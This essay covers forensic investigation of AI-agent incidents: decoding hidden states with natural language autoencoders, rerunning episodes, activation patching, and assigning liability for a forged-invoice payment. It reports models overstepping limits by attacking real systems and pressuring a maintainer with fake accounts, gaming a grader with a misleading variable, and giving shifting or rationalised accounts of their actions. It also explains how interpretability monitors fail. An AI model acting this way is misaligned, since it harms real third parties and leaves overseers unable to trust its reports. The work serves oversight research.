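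The formula does not require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the team first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and guess what a language model would be "thinking" about at the end of each one. They trained both parts on these guesses and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

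During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". Its output didn't mention a grader, but the NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead one. Of the methods here, the NLA comes closest to recovering lost reasoning about a broken rule.

An NLA is more useful when another method can check it. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. A second method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that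 the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.

Describing one hidden state takes about 500 tokens, so describing one layer's state at every token of the 20,000-token invoice episode would take 10 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing only the episode's 50 continuous thoughts would take 25,000 tokens. But an NLA trained on hidden states from ordinary text has never processed a state produced by feeding a vector back into the model, so its descriptions of continuous thoughts might be unreliable.

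A lack of suspicious descriptions is only weak evidence that a model did nothing wrong. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. The results also depend on which layer the NLA is trained on. When the researchers looked for a hidden motive they had planted in another model, an NLA trained near the middle of the network named the root cause, while one trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

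### What the tools added to Anthropic's investigation

Anthropic used NLAs and a simpler tool called the template lens to assess the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. To build a template for a word such as "perhaps", researchers average the hidden states that come just before that word across a large body of text. The template lens then measures how closely a state from the incident resembles that average. It returns one score per word, and a high score for "perhaps" could mean that the model was in doubt or only that the sentence resembled ones where people write "perhaps". The only safeguard against misreading the score is to run the same measurement on comparable text.

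| What Anthropic examined | Signal | Rate | Rate in a comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated | NLA description carrying a "this is real" signal | 44 of 234 (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5: sentences calling the environment simulated | Raised template-lens scores for words such as "probably" | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% |
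| Mythos 5: follow-up answers calling its actions harmless | Stable NLA signal of rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | None reported |
| Internal research model: answers that it would not attack a real target, after which it carried on | Stable NLA signal of rationalisation | 10 of 210 (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

The 44 actions look like the best evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic counted an action only if the surrounding text neither contained the word "real" nor questioned the simulation, so the NLA could not simply have copied either from that text. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout, while the NLA described a "real Stripe Checkout page" with a payment button. But "real" is ambiguous, because a model that firmly believed in the simulation might still represent the page as a working checkout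 and not an error message. It would help to know how often the same signal appears when Mythos 5 is in an actual simulation, but Anthropic does not report this.

The template-lens result does have a control, so an investigator can estimate how much weight to give it. The ratio of the two rates is 11.6 / 8.2, or about 1.4. Suppose the investigator starts with a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2) that the model had unwritten doubts. Treating 1.4 as the strength of evidence from one raised score changes the odds to 1.4 to 2, a probability of about 41%. The ratio is only a rough measure of that strength because the control sentences did not come from a model known to have no doubts.

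Multiplying the ratio across many positions can overstate the evidence, because neighbouring positions share nearly all of their context and a single turn of phrase can raise the score at several of them at once. Ten raised scores would give a combined ratio of around 30 and a probability of about 94%, but ten positions in one sentence may provide little more evidence than one.

For the follow-up answers, Anthropic counted a rationalisation signal as stable if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five NLA runs. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that the NLA may have been describing the text of the answers rather than a hidden motive, because the model was arguing in them that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued afterwards.

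Anthropic tried to rule this out for the internal research model by looking at answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The NLA gave no reliable sign of rationalisation in those answers. But they contain no argument for continuing, so the benign reading also predicts no such sign. The comparison may also have been small. The model said it would not proceed in 225 answers, but carried on after 210 of them. If Anthropic compared only the remaining 15, a signal that appears in 5% of such answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance.

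Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive", which seems right. The results are consistent with the other evidence that the model's confidence was unjustified. But they depended on the readable trace. Anthropic chose the 234 actions because the model had written that the environment was simulated, and looked for a mismatch between those words and the hidden states. If Mythos 5 had reasoned only in vectors, Anthropic would have had no written claim to compare with the NLA's output.

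### Confabulation

Confabulation is a fluent explanation that does not correspond to what the model computed. Researchers can measure it most easily in an NLA's claims about the input, because they can check these against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. The errors tend to be close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true.

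Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for an investigator to judge a single claim. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether reconstruction quality can reveal false claims, using a publicly released NLA. The NLA's own description of a state produced a better reconstruction than a description of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It produced a better reconstruction than the same description with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by guessing.

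For the invoice agent, "the call has been made" and "the call has not been made" would be such a pair. Denamganaï's test was also lenient, because the reconstructor's output could be compared with the true hidden state, which a human reader cannot interpret. The false claims also contradicted the conversation, so an investigator could have caught them by reading the log, but claims about what a model intends cannot be checked that way.

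Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness follows from the training objective. A description might list apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then claim that the model is choosing to deliver bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to rebuild the vector, in which case the claim could be replaced with a false account of the state's purpose while lowering the score little or not at all. A good reconstruction shows that the description picks out the right state, but it may not test the description's account of what the state was doing, which is what an investigator most wants to know.

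Experiments support the argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes NLAs trained from deliberately bad starting guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. These NLAs reconstructed hidden states almost as well as normal NLAs did, although 99.3% of their statements were implausible. NLA descriptions may therefore make sense largely because of the guesses that Claude wrote before the main training began. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each state contained. The two halves of the NLA consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

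Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, and Denamganaï found the same when an unrelated model rewrote them. These tests make it less likely that larger NLAs use a private code that hides information in odd phrasing, but they do not show that the plain meaning of a description is true.

### Newer decoders

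Several projects in 2026 tried to make decoders more accurate or easier to check. Many of them use "taboo" models, which researchers train to keep a word secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the common objection that NLAs may just rewrite nearby text without using the hidden state. It describes giving the same text to three versions of a model, each with a different secret word. The NLA produced three different answers, and the differences could not have come from the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes subtracting the original model's state from the altered model's state and decoding the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. This could help a company that has fine-tuned a supplier's model find out what the fine-tuning changed.

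*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes decoding phrases of several tokens by scoring a list of candidate phrases against the hidden state. It also includes a check of whether the ranking changes when a different hidden state is scored against the same list, which would be useful with any decoder.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens looks for words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce later, not just next. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, recommends it as a useful but limited source of hypotheses about unusual behaviour. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Many of the continuous-thought models researchers have studied are built on GPT-2 small, so the logit lens may still be the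 better choice for them.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) comes closest to testing what an incident investigator needs. In one test, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had to complete clerical tasks with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as made up. But scores on this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare NLAs.

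Their improved NLA reads many layers at once, takes in a summary of earlier positions, and gets a short final round of training that rewards true claims. It did better on most tests and made fewer false claims. When the researchers rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. With more ordinary training, the NLAs also became worse at revealing the steps behind a mathematical answer, even as their reconstructions improved.

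None of these changes to the NLA meaningfully improved accuracy on one test. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A separate model then tried to work out the cause from the NLA's description, but its accuracy stopped improving early in training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

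That is a serious limit, because the dispute over the invoice is about this kind of change. The claim that the forged note deceived the agent means that the agent would have asked for a call if the note had not been there.

### Validating a decoder when the model never wrote its reasoning

Most of these decoders depend on written language. SIM-CoT needs written steps, NLAs start from Claude's guesses, and Coconut and CODI were trained on written solutions before anyone tried to decode their vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may come from that training, and that the logit lens may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning during its initial training. If a decoder produces nonsense from such a model, it could mean that the decoder is bad or that the reasoning has no close equivalent in words.

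A developer can partly test a decoder by training copies of the model to hide known facts or pursue known goals, then checking whether the decoder finds them. But finding a planted secret word does not show that the decoder would find a reason that arose on its own. Šekrst and Geld point out that in a production model there is no known answer to check against for hidden goals and deception, the behaviours that are most important for these tools to catch.

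A developer could instead make the model easier to read before anything goes wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes training the model so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its hidden states. New NLAs then described those facts accurately in the artificial setting, without private codes. For a payment agent, one such fact could be whether anyone has confirmed the account by telephone. Like a probe, this method covers only questions that someone thought to ask in advance.

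The most relevant test for incident investigation would reuse the staged invoices proposed for training a probe. Every episode contains a note, and rerunning the episode without the note shows whether it deceived the agent. The investigator would give a reader only the decoded descriptions from the original runs and ask which agents the note had deceived. A decoder that only paraphrases the note would fail, because the note is in every episode. But this is Bazzani and Mossing's black-square test with invoices in place of multiple-choice questions, and better NLAs did not clearly improve results on that test. Until a decoder passes, a decoded sentence such as "finance has already confirmed the account" is a hypothesis that the investigator still has to test with reruns.

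## Re-running the episode to test causes

A hidden state that decodes to "finance has already confirmed the account" might only reflect the text of the forged note, even if the note didn't lead to the payment. An investigator can test whether it did by running the model again without the note, which doesn't require readable reasoning.

### Restarting from a saved point

In resampling, the investigator picks a point in the recorded episode, such as the moment before the agent opened an email, and gives the model everything it had received and written up to then, with one thing changed. They let the model continue and record what it does. Because the model's output is partly random, they repeat this many times and compare the results with unedited runs.

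The agent must not reach the real bank, so a simulation must supply the tool results. When Anthropic resampled its own incidents over several turns, a Claude model simulated the tool results, and a language model judged whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate of harmful action, because a judge that is too strict will tend to be too strict in both conditions.

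In the invoice case, each explanation leads to a different prediction:

| Edit | If the note deceived the agent | If it misread the exemption | If it skipped the call to meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the forged note | Asks for a call | Still pays | Still pays |
| Add to the rules that the exemption does not cover calls | Still pays | Asks for a call | Still pays |
| Move the deadline to next week | Still pays | Still pays | Asks for a call |

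In practice, causes may interact. A hurried agent might accept a weak note that it would otherwise have questioned, so removing either the note or the deadline would stop the payment. To find such interactions, the investigator can test all eight combinations of the three edits, which takes 800 runs at 100 per combination. If the agent still pays with all three edits, its reason is probably one that nobody has listed.

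Resampling takes more care with a model that reasons in continuous thoughts, which are vectors rather than text. Any thought the model computed after reading the note may carry some of the note's content, so deleting the note but keeping the stored thoughts could leave part of it in place. An investigator can't cut that content out of a vector the way they could cut the sentence about finance from a written trace, so they have to discard every thought after the edit and let the model compute new ones.

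Rerunning a model reveals less when it reasons in latent space than when it reasons in text. Apart from rounding differences, the prompt alone determines the latent reasoning, so runs start to differ only when the model writes tokens. Restarting the model a hundred times in the middle of its latent reasoning is therefore pointless unless the investigator also edits something.

### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

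Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, kept writing that its internet was simulated. To test whether its actions depended on this, Anthropic restarted it at action 58, when it was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. Researchers edited the preceding turn to include signs that the network was real or fake, such as certificate details, then let the model run for five turns.

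At action 67, signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, whichever signs it received. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, and changing the signs again had no significant effect.

An investigator could count the actions of a model that reasons in vectors, and could conclude from the steady 45% that evidence of this strength did not control the behaviour. But measuring the rise from 11% to 88% required reading what the model wrote. Without that text, the investigator couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 had overlooked the new evidence or had noticed it and carried on.

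Stronger evidence did change the model's actions. When Anthropic added a line saying that a server was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica, the model never continued with its original upload route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

An edit is most useful when it separates two explanations. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and it might have been responding to how real the site looked or to whether it thought it had permission. Anthropic tested both:

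| Added to the transcript | Runs that only read pages or data | Runs that changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass a login | Total that engaged the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| Operator's message forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

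The actions alone show that permission mattered more than realism. The percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 runs per condition. With so few runs, the real effect behind the gap between 69% and 67% could be as large as about 20 points, but the fall to 23% is far too large to be chance. The operator's message is weaker evidence about the original decision because it is also an order, and a model that obeys an order not to attack might previously have attacked for many different reasons.

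### Momentum

An investigator who restarts the model too late can underestimate the effect of an edit. Near Mythos 5's harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour in its reruns may come from the model continuing what it had already been doing in the transcript.

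If the investigator removed the note but restarted the invoice agent after it had looked up the new bank details, the agent might also pay because it was continuing a task it had already begun. Restarting from several points helps show when the agent made its decision. Suppose it goes on to pay in 15% of runs that start before it reads the note, in 70% of runs that start just after, and at nearly the same rate from later points. The decision was then mostly made by the time the agent had read the note.

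### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

Momentum also complicates replays of another attack by Mythos 5. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, which AISI (2026) calls an attempted supply-chain attack, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

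Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated replications of the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they gave the model a standard compaction summary, the short text that replaces an agent's earlier history when its context fills up. They then either let it continue or asked it whether attacking would be harmful. The question could not influence the attack because the two were on separate branches.

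Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation, but this did not lower the attack rate. The same experiment would work on a model that reasons in vectors, if its software discards the old vectors at compaction, because the summary, the action and the answer are all text.

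This seems to conflict with the PyPI replays, where one plain line stopped the original attack. The position of the evidence may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI edited a summary of past events. The scope reminders had lost more than half their effect after three turns, so evidence placed further back may also have less effect. The simulation may also have weakened AISI's evidence, because Mythos 5 often reasoned, correctly in the replays, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

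Järviniemi and colleagues found the model's justifications for this conclusion invalid. According to The Indian Express, none of the faulty justifications favoured the targets being real, which AISI considers a sign of bias. Careless reasoning would be expected to err in both directions. But a model that had noticed real signs of a simulation would also err mostly in one direction, so the pattern would be stronger evidence of bias in a replay that the model could not distinguish from reality. AISI found similar inconsistencies in other developers' models, including GPT-6 Astra, but tested only cybersecurity tasks.

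*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This suggests that the situation alone did not make the attack inevitable. The 83% figure is not the chance of an attack from the start of the task, since only nine of the 43 original runs contained any unsanctioned action. An investigator can make almost any outcome look likely by choosing a late starting point. The comparison between models is also limited, because the other models continue from actions they did not take and might never have taken. Anthropic noted this limitation in similar tests on its own incidents.

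### Writing a reason into the trace

With a readable trace, an investigator can test a reason directly by inserting it into the model's reasoning. The internal research model had broken into a neighbouring system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic re-ran the episode from that point, let the model take up to ten actions, and counted how often it stood down.

| Change | Runs in which the model stood down |
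|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name or other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Sentence in its reasoning that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral sentence in its reasoning | 14% |
| Sentence in its reasoning that the environment is real | 100% |

The neutral sentence is a control, because interrupting a model's reasoning with any sentence might change its behaviour. The difference between 14% and 100% can be attributed to the sentence's meaning. So this model would reliably have stopped if its reasoning had stated that the environment was real. That does not prove it had failed to recognise this during the original attack, since an explicit sentence might have more influence than a doubt the model never wrote down.

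When the model reasons in vectors, the investigator cannot insert the sentence "nobody has rung the supplier" into its reasoning. They could put it in the input instead, but the Mythos 5 replays show that a model can receive evidence, even acknowledge it, and behave as before. The closest equivalent is to copy in a vector from another run. For the invoice agent, the investigator could stage two episodes that differ only in whether reliable records show that an employee called the supplier or that nobody did. They could then copy a continuous thought from the "no call" episode into a re-run of the incident in place of the sentence.

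A whole thought may also carry details such as the supplier's name or the amount. To leave those mostly alone, the investigator can stage many such pairs and add only the average difference:

z′ = z + α(m₀ − m₁)

Here z is the recorded thought, m₀ is the average thought when nobody has made the call, m₁ is the average when someone has, and α sets the strength of the edit. The model must then recompute all its later thoughts, because the recorded ones would bring the old information back.

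This edit also needs a control. Instead of the neutral sentence, the investigator could use a difference vector taken from episodes that vary only in the invoice's date. A random vector of the same length would show how the model reacts to any disturbance. Unlike with a sentence, though, the investigator has to infer what a vector means. If the edit has no effect, the agent's decision may not have depended on whether anyone had made the call, or the vector may have failed to represent that.

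### Asking the model about its actions

An investigator can also pause a rerun and ask the model what it is doing. A model that reasons in vectors still answers in words, but the answer is new text produced in response to the question, not the lost reasoning itself. Small changes to the question can alter the answer.

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model answered every time that it was not authorised. An investigator could treat these answers as evidence of an honest mistake about permission or as an admission that the model had none.

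Mythos 5's answers depended on when researchers asked and on the supposed audience. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers. That rate fell to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. After the second compaction, the rate rose to about 40%, although the facts had not become clearer. It was 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% otherwise.

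Challenging the model often changed its answer. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In all the cases where it had acknowledged some possibility of harm, this question led it to claim certainty instead 56% of the time and to stop or scale back its actions only 7% of the time.

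The model's answers also revealed less than its chain of thought did. Signs of a real network at action 67 had raised acknowledgement in its written reasoning to 88%. Anthropic combined the runs from actions 58 and 67 and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged this in 17% of answers after such signs and 10% without them, and the margins of error overlapped. The two measures differ, because a model can suspect that a network is real and still deny that it is doing harm. But an investigator with only the answers would have missed most of the change.

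An agent's answers to follow-up questions are more useful as measurements than as testimony about why it acted. The investigator should fix the wording in advance, ask the questions on separate branches of the re-run that start at many points in the episode, and compare the answers with the agent's actions. For the invoice agent, "What is the status of this invoice?" is a better opening question than "Did finance confirm the account?", which suggests the explanation being tested.

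### Copying hidden states between runs

Removing the forged note can show that it affected the payment, but not which hidden states carried its effect. Activation patching tests this with three runs. The clean run is the recorded episode, including the note. The corrupted run is the same episode with the note replaced by one of equal length on another subject, so that every position still lines up. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted input, but the investigator overwrites one hidden state with the matching state from the clean run. If the agent then pays, that state carried something from the note sufficient to affect the payment.

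Aswal and colleagues score the result as an indirect effect:

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares each run's next-token probabilities with those of the clean run:

KL = Σ p_clean × ln(p_clean / p_other)

Suppose the invoice agent's next token can only be "pay" or "ask":

| Run | Pay | Ask | KL from the clean run |
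|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.146 |
| Patched | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.116 |

IE = 1 − 0.116 / 1.146 ≈ 0.90

An IE of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means that it restored nothing. The score can differ from the share of the probability gap that the patch closed. In this example, the patch raised the chance of paying from 0.20 to 0.70, which closed 71% of the gap to the clean run's 0.90, yet the IE was 0.90. The IE is negative when a patch moves the behaviour further from the clean run. If this patch had lowered the chance of paying to 0.10, the IE would be about −0.53. In their experiments, Aswal and colleagues used a different problem as the corrupted input and averaged the divergence over the tokens of the answer, leaving out fixed openings such as "The answer is:".

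### Patterns that appear without the loop

Aswal and colleagues mainly warn about conclusions investigators might draw before running any such test. Earlier researchers decoded Coconut's continuous thoughts on graph puzzles and found that probability was spread over several possible next steps, then became increasingly concentrated on the right one. They interpreted this as a search along many routes at once.

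Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on the same schedule as Coconut but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned tokens, which removed the loop. The control showed the same pattern as Coconut. A version of Coconut that kept the loop but had a partly shuffled training schedule showed the opposite pattern. On arithmetic, hidden states from the model without a loop decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. A readable pattern in a continuous thought is therefore poor evidence that the model reached its answer through the loop.

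The table compares the accuracy of Coconut and CODI, with and without their thoughts, with that of these two extra models:

| Model | Graph puzzle: with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic: with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, partly shuffled training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without a loop | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

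Coconut's answers therefore hardly depended on the thoughts that had looked like a search. Patching gave a consistent result on the graph puzzle, where copying hidden states from the prompt restored the clean answer and copying the thoughts restored nothing. On arithmetic, copying a single thought had a small effect, but copying all of them together produced the strongest recovery in both versions of Coconut and in CODI.

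An investigator who patched the thoughts one at a time could therefore miss most of their influence. Testing every combination is manageable for six thoughts, which have 63, but not for 50, which have more than a quadrillion. It makes more sense to patch them all first and then test smaller groups to narrow the search.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's forward chaining can show that a decoded vector depends on a number in the prompt. To support a decoded reason, an investigator also has to show that the answer depends on the vector, by changing the vector and seeing whether the answer changes.

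### Backup pathways and unnatural edits

A hidden state may have contributed to the original run even if removing it changes nothing. Language models often have several internal routes to the same output, and when an edit blocks one, another can take over. The invoice agent's continuous thoughts might have carried "the call has been made" to the payment step. If an investigator erased that information from the thoughts, the agent could still use attention to read it from the forged note. To rule this out, the investigator would have to patch both the thoughts and the hidden states at the note's tokens at the same time.

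Aswal and colleagues found signs of unused influence on the graph puzzle. They identified the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, and then rescaled only that part:

h′ = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

Here h is the thought, B contains the sensitive directions, and BBᵀh is the part of the thought that lies along them. Setting α to 0 removes that part, and a value above 1 amplifies it. On the graph puzzle, removing the sensitive part made no difference, but amplifying it with high values of α, which went up to 100, changed the answers of Coconut and the control without a loop significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive part reduced accuracy in every model, while removing random directions had no effect.

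A hidden state amplified a hundredfold is nothing like the states a model produces in ordinary use, so the experiment shows that the graph thoughts could affect an answer, but not that they did so in any normal run. Milder edits can also be unnatural, because a patched run combines a state from one episode with the context of another, and the model may never have processed such a combination. Coconut with shuffled training did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so a change in accuracy after an edit does not directly measure how much the thoughts contributed. Aswal and colleagues consider influence under such edits necessary for a causal explanation but not sufficient, because more than one mechanism can fit the same result.

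The investigator also needs the exact version of the model that acted. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed latent reasoning models through training and tested them on problems edited so that the correct answer changed. Accuracy could improve while the models became less responsive to these edits. The researchers also intervened on all the latent states in mathematics problems, using one format where the model chose between two options and another where it produced its own answer. Over training, sensitivity rose in one format and fell in the other. A causal test could therefore give the wrong result for the invoice agent's payment if it used a later version of the agent or a simplified yes-or-no form of the decision.

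### A tendency and a single decision

Reruns measure what a model tends to do from a given point, but an investigator usually wants to know why it did something once. For example, the original transcript suggests that the internal research model recognised a real company and behaved well by stopping. But it stopped in only 5.5% of the unedited reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

The chance that the model would stop during a run depends on how its decisions are related. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 130 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹³, or about 52%. If its decisions were strongly correlated, a run that did not stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

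Suppose the invoice agent pays without a call in 60 of 100 reruns with the forged note and in 20 of 100 without it. The note clearly raises the rate, but some of the 60 payments might have happened anyway. If repeating the first 100 runs with the same random choices but without the note would also produce 20 payments, then at most 20 of the 60 would have happened anyway. The note therefore caused at least 40 of the 60, or two-thirds. It could have caused all 60, if every run that pays without the note would have asked for a call with it. So the chance that the note caused a typical payment of this kind is between 67% and 100%.

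Saving the seed for the model's random choices only somewhat narrows the range of outcomes. The investigator can repeat the episode with the same seed and without the note. Once the model writes a different word, however, the remaining random numbers apply to different choices.

Investigators can also discard reruns that don't match the incident. The log contains a sequence of tool calls and the comment "Known supplier, amount as expected", so they can estimate the note's effect using only reruns that reproduce both. A readable trace would let them exclude reruns in which the agent gave a different reason for paying. With only the log, a run in which the agent trusted the note can look identical to one in which it misread the exemption, so both stay in the sample.

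## Assigning responsibility from internal evidence

Even if the reruns show that the forged note probably caused the payment, the company still has to find out who should bear the loss of €48,200. It normally still owes the packaging firm its money, and the fraudster may never be found. Whether it can recover anything from the model's developer or an insurer depends on several separate questions, and knowing the agent's reasoning helps answer only some of them.

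### What blame depends on

| Question | Action log | Readable trace | Stored hidden states | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the harm? | Shows the payment, the account and the agent's inputs | May name the input the agent relied on | Show which information was present, but not whether it mattered | Best evidence, because removing an input shows whether the payment depended on it |
| Whose choice made it likely? | Shows instructions and permissions | Rarely helps | Rarely help | Show how much a choice mattered, by changing it |
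| What did the model represent about the risk? | Only what the agent put in its outputs | Best evidence, if it is faithful | Partial evidence, through probes and decoders | Show a tendency, not the state in this episode |
| Could people have foreseen the harm? | Older logs may contain similar failures | Older traces may contain warnings | Rarely help | Show how easily testing would have exposed the problem |

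Only the question of what the model represented needs evidence from inside the model. Foreseeability depends on what a careful developer or company would have expected before letting the agent make payments, and most of the evidence for that is in test reports, emails and published system cards.

Reruns can add to this evidence. If the agent makes a mistake with probability p, a company that had staged n similar invoices before launch would have seen the mistake at least once with probability:

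1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent pays without a call in 60% of runs with a forged note, four staged invoices would have had a 97% chance of exposing the problem, and a company that staged none can hardly call the failure unforeseeable. If the agent pays without a call in only 1% of those runs, the company would have needed 299 staged invoices for a 95% chance of seeing it, and has a much better excuse. The calculation assumes that someone would have thought to test a forged confirmation, which seems fair because the company already had a rule against this kind of fraud.

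### Dividing responsibility for the invoice

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who builds it into a working system, and the user who gives it a task. In the invoice case, the manufacturing company is the deployer, the employee who told the agent to clear all due invoices by five o'clock is the user, and the attacker is a fourth party.

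| Party | Contribution | Does it matter why the agent paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Sent the false invoice and the forged note | Hardly. The fraud needed the false invoice under every explanation |
| Company | Let the agent pay into a changed account without proof of a call | No. A block in the payment system would have stopped the payment whatever the agent's reason |
| Employee | Set the deadline | Yes. The deadline contributed only if the agent skipped the call to meet it |
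| Developer | Trained the model | Yes. Believing a forged message, misreading a rule and overriding a rule are different faults |

After the attacker, the company carries most of the responsibility, because it told the agent to follow the payment rules but its payment system would accept a transfer even if the agent hadn't followed them. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes this gap, in which users authorise an outcome in ordinary language while software grants permission for each separate operation.

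A better record could have closed that gap. Legal Reader's *Before a Legal AI Agent Files Anything, Require an Action Receipt* recommends that both the agent and the system receiving an action should record who authorised it, which permission applied and who approved it. Here, the payment system could have refused any changed account until the employee who made the call had confirmed the change directly, which would have made the forged note useless.

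US judges have a classic way to decide whether skipping a precaution was careless, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if:

B < P × L

The formula uses the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L), none of which describes the agent's reasoning. If a phone call costs €5 in staff time, it is worth making whenever the chance of losing €48,200 is above about 1 in 9,600.

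The developer's share of responsibility is harder to settle. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model tends to override rules when a deadline is close, and the developer did not warn customers. That would be a serious failing, but it would have contributed to this loss only if the agent had skipped the call to meet the deadline, not if the note had deceived it. Evidence about the agent's reason could therefore decide who pays in a dispute between the company and the developer.

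### The case for scrutable AI

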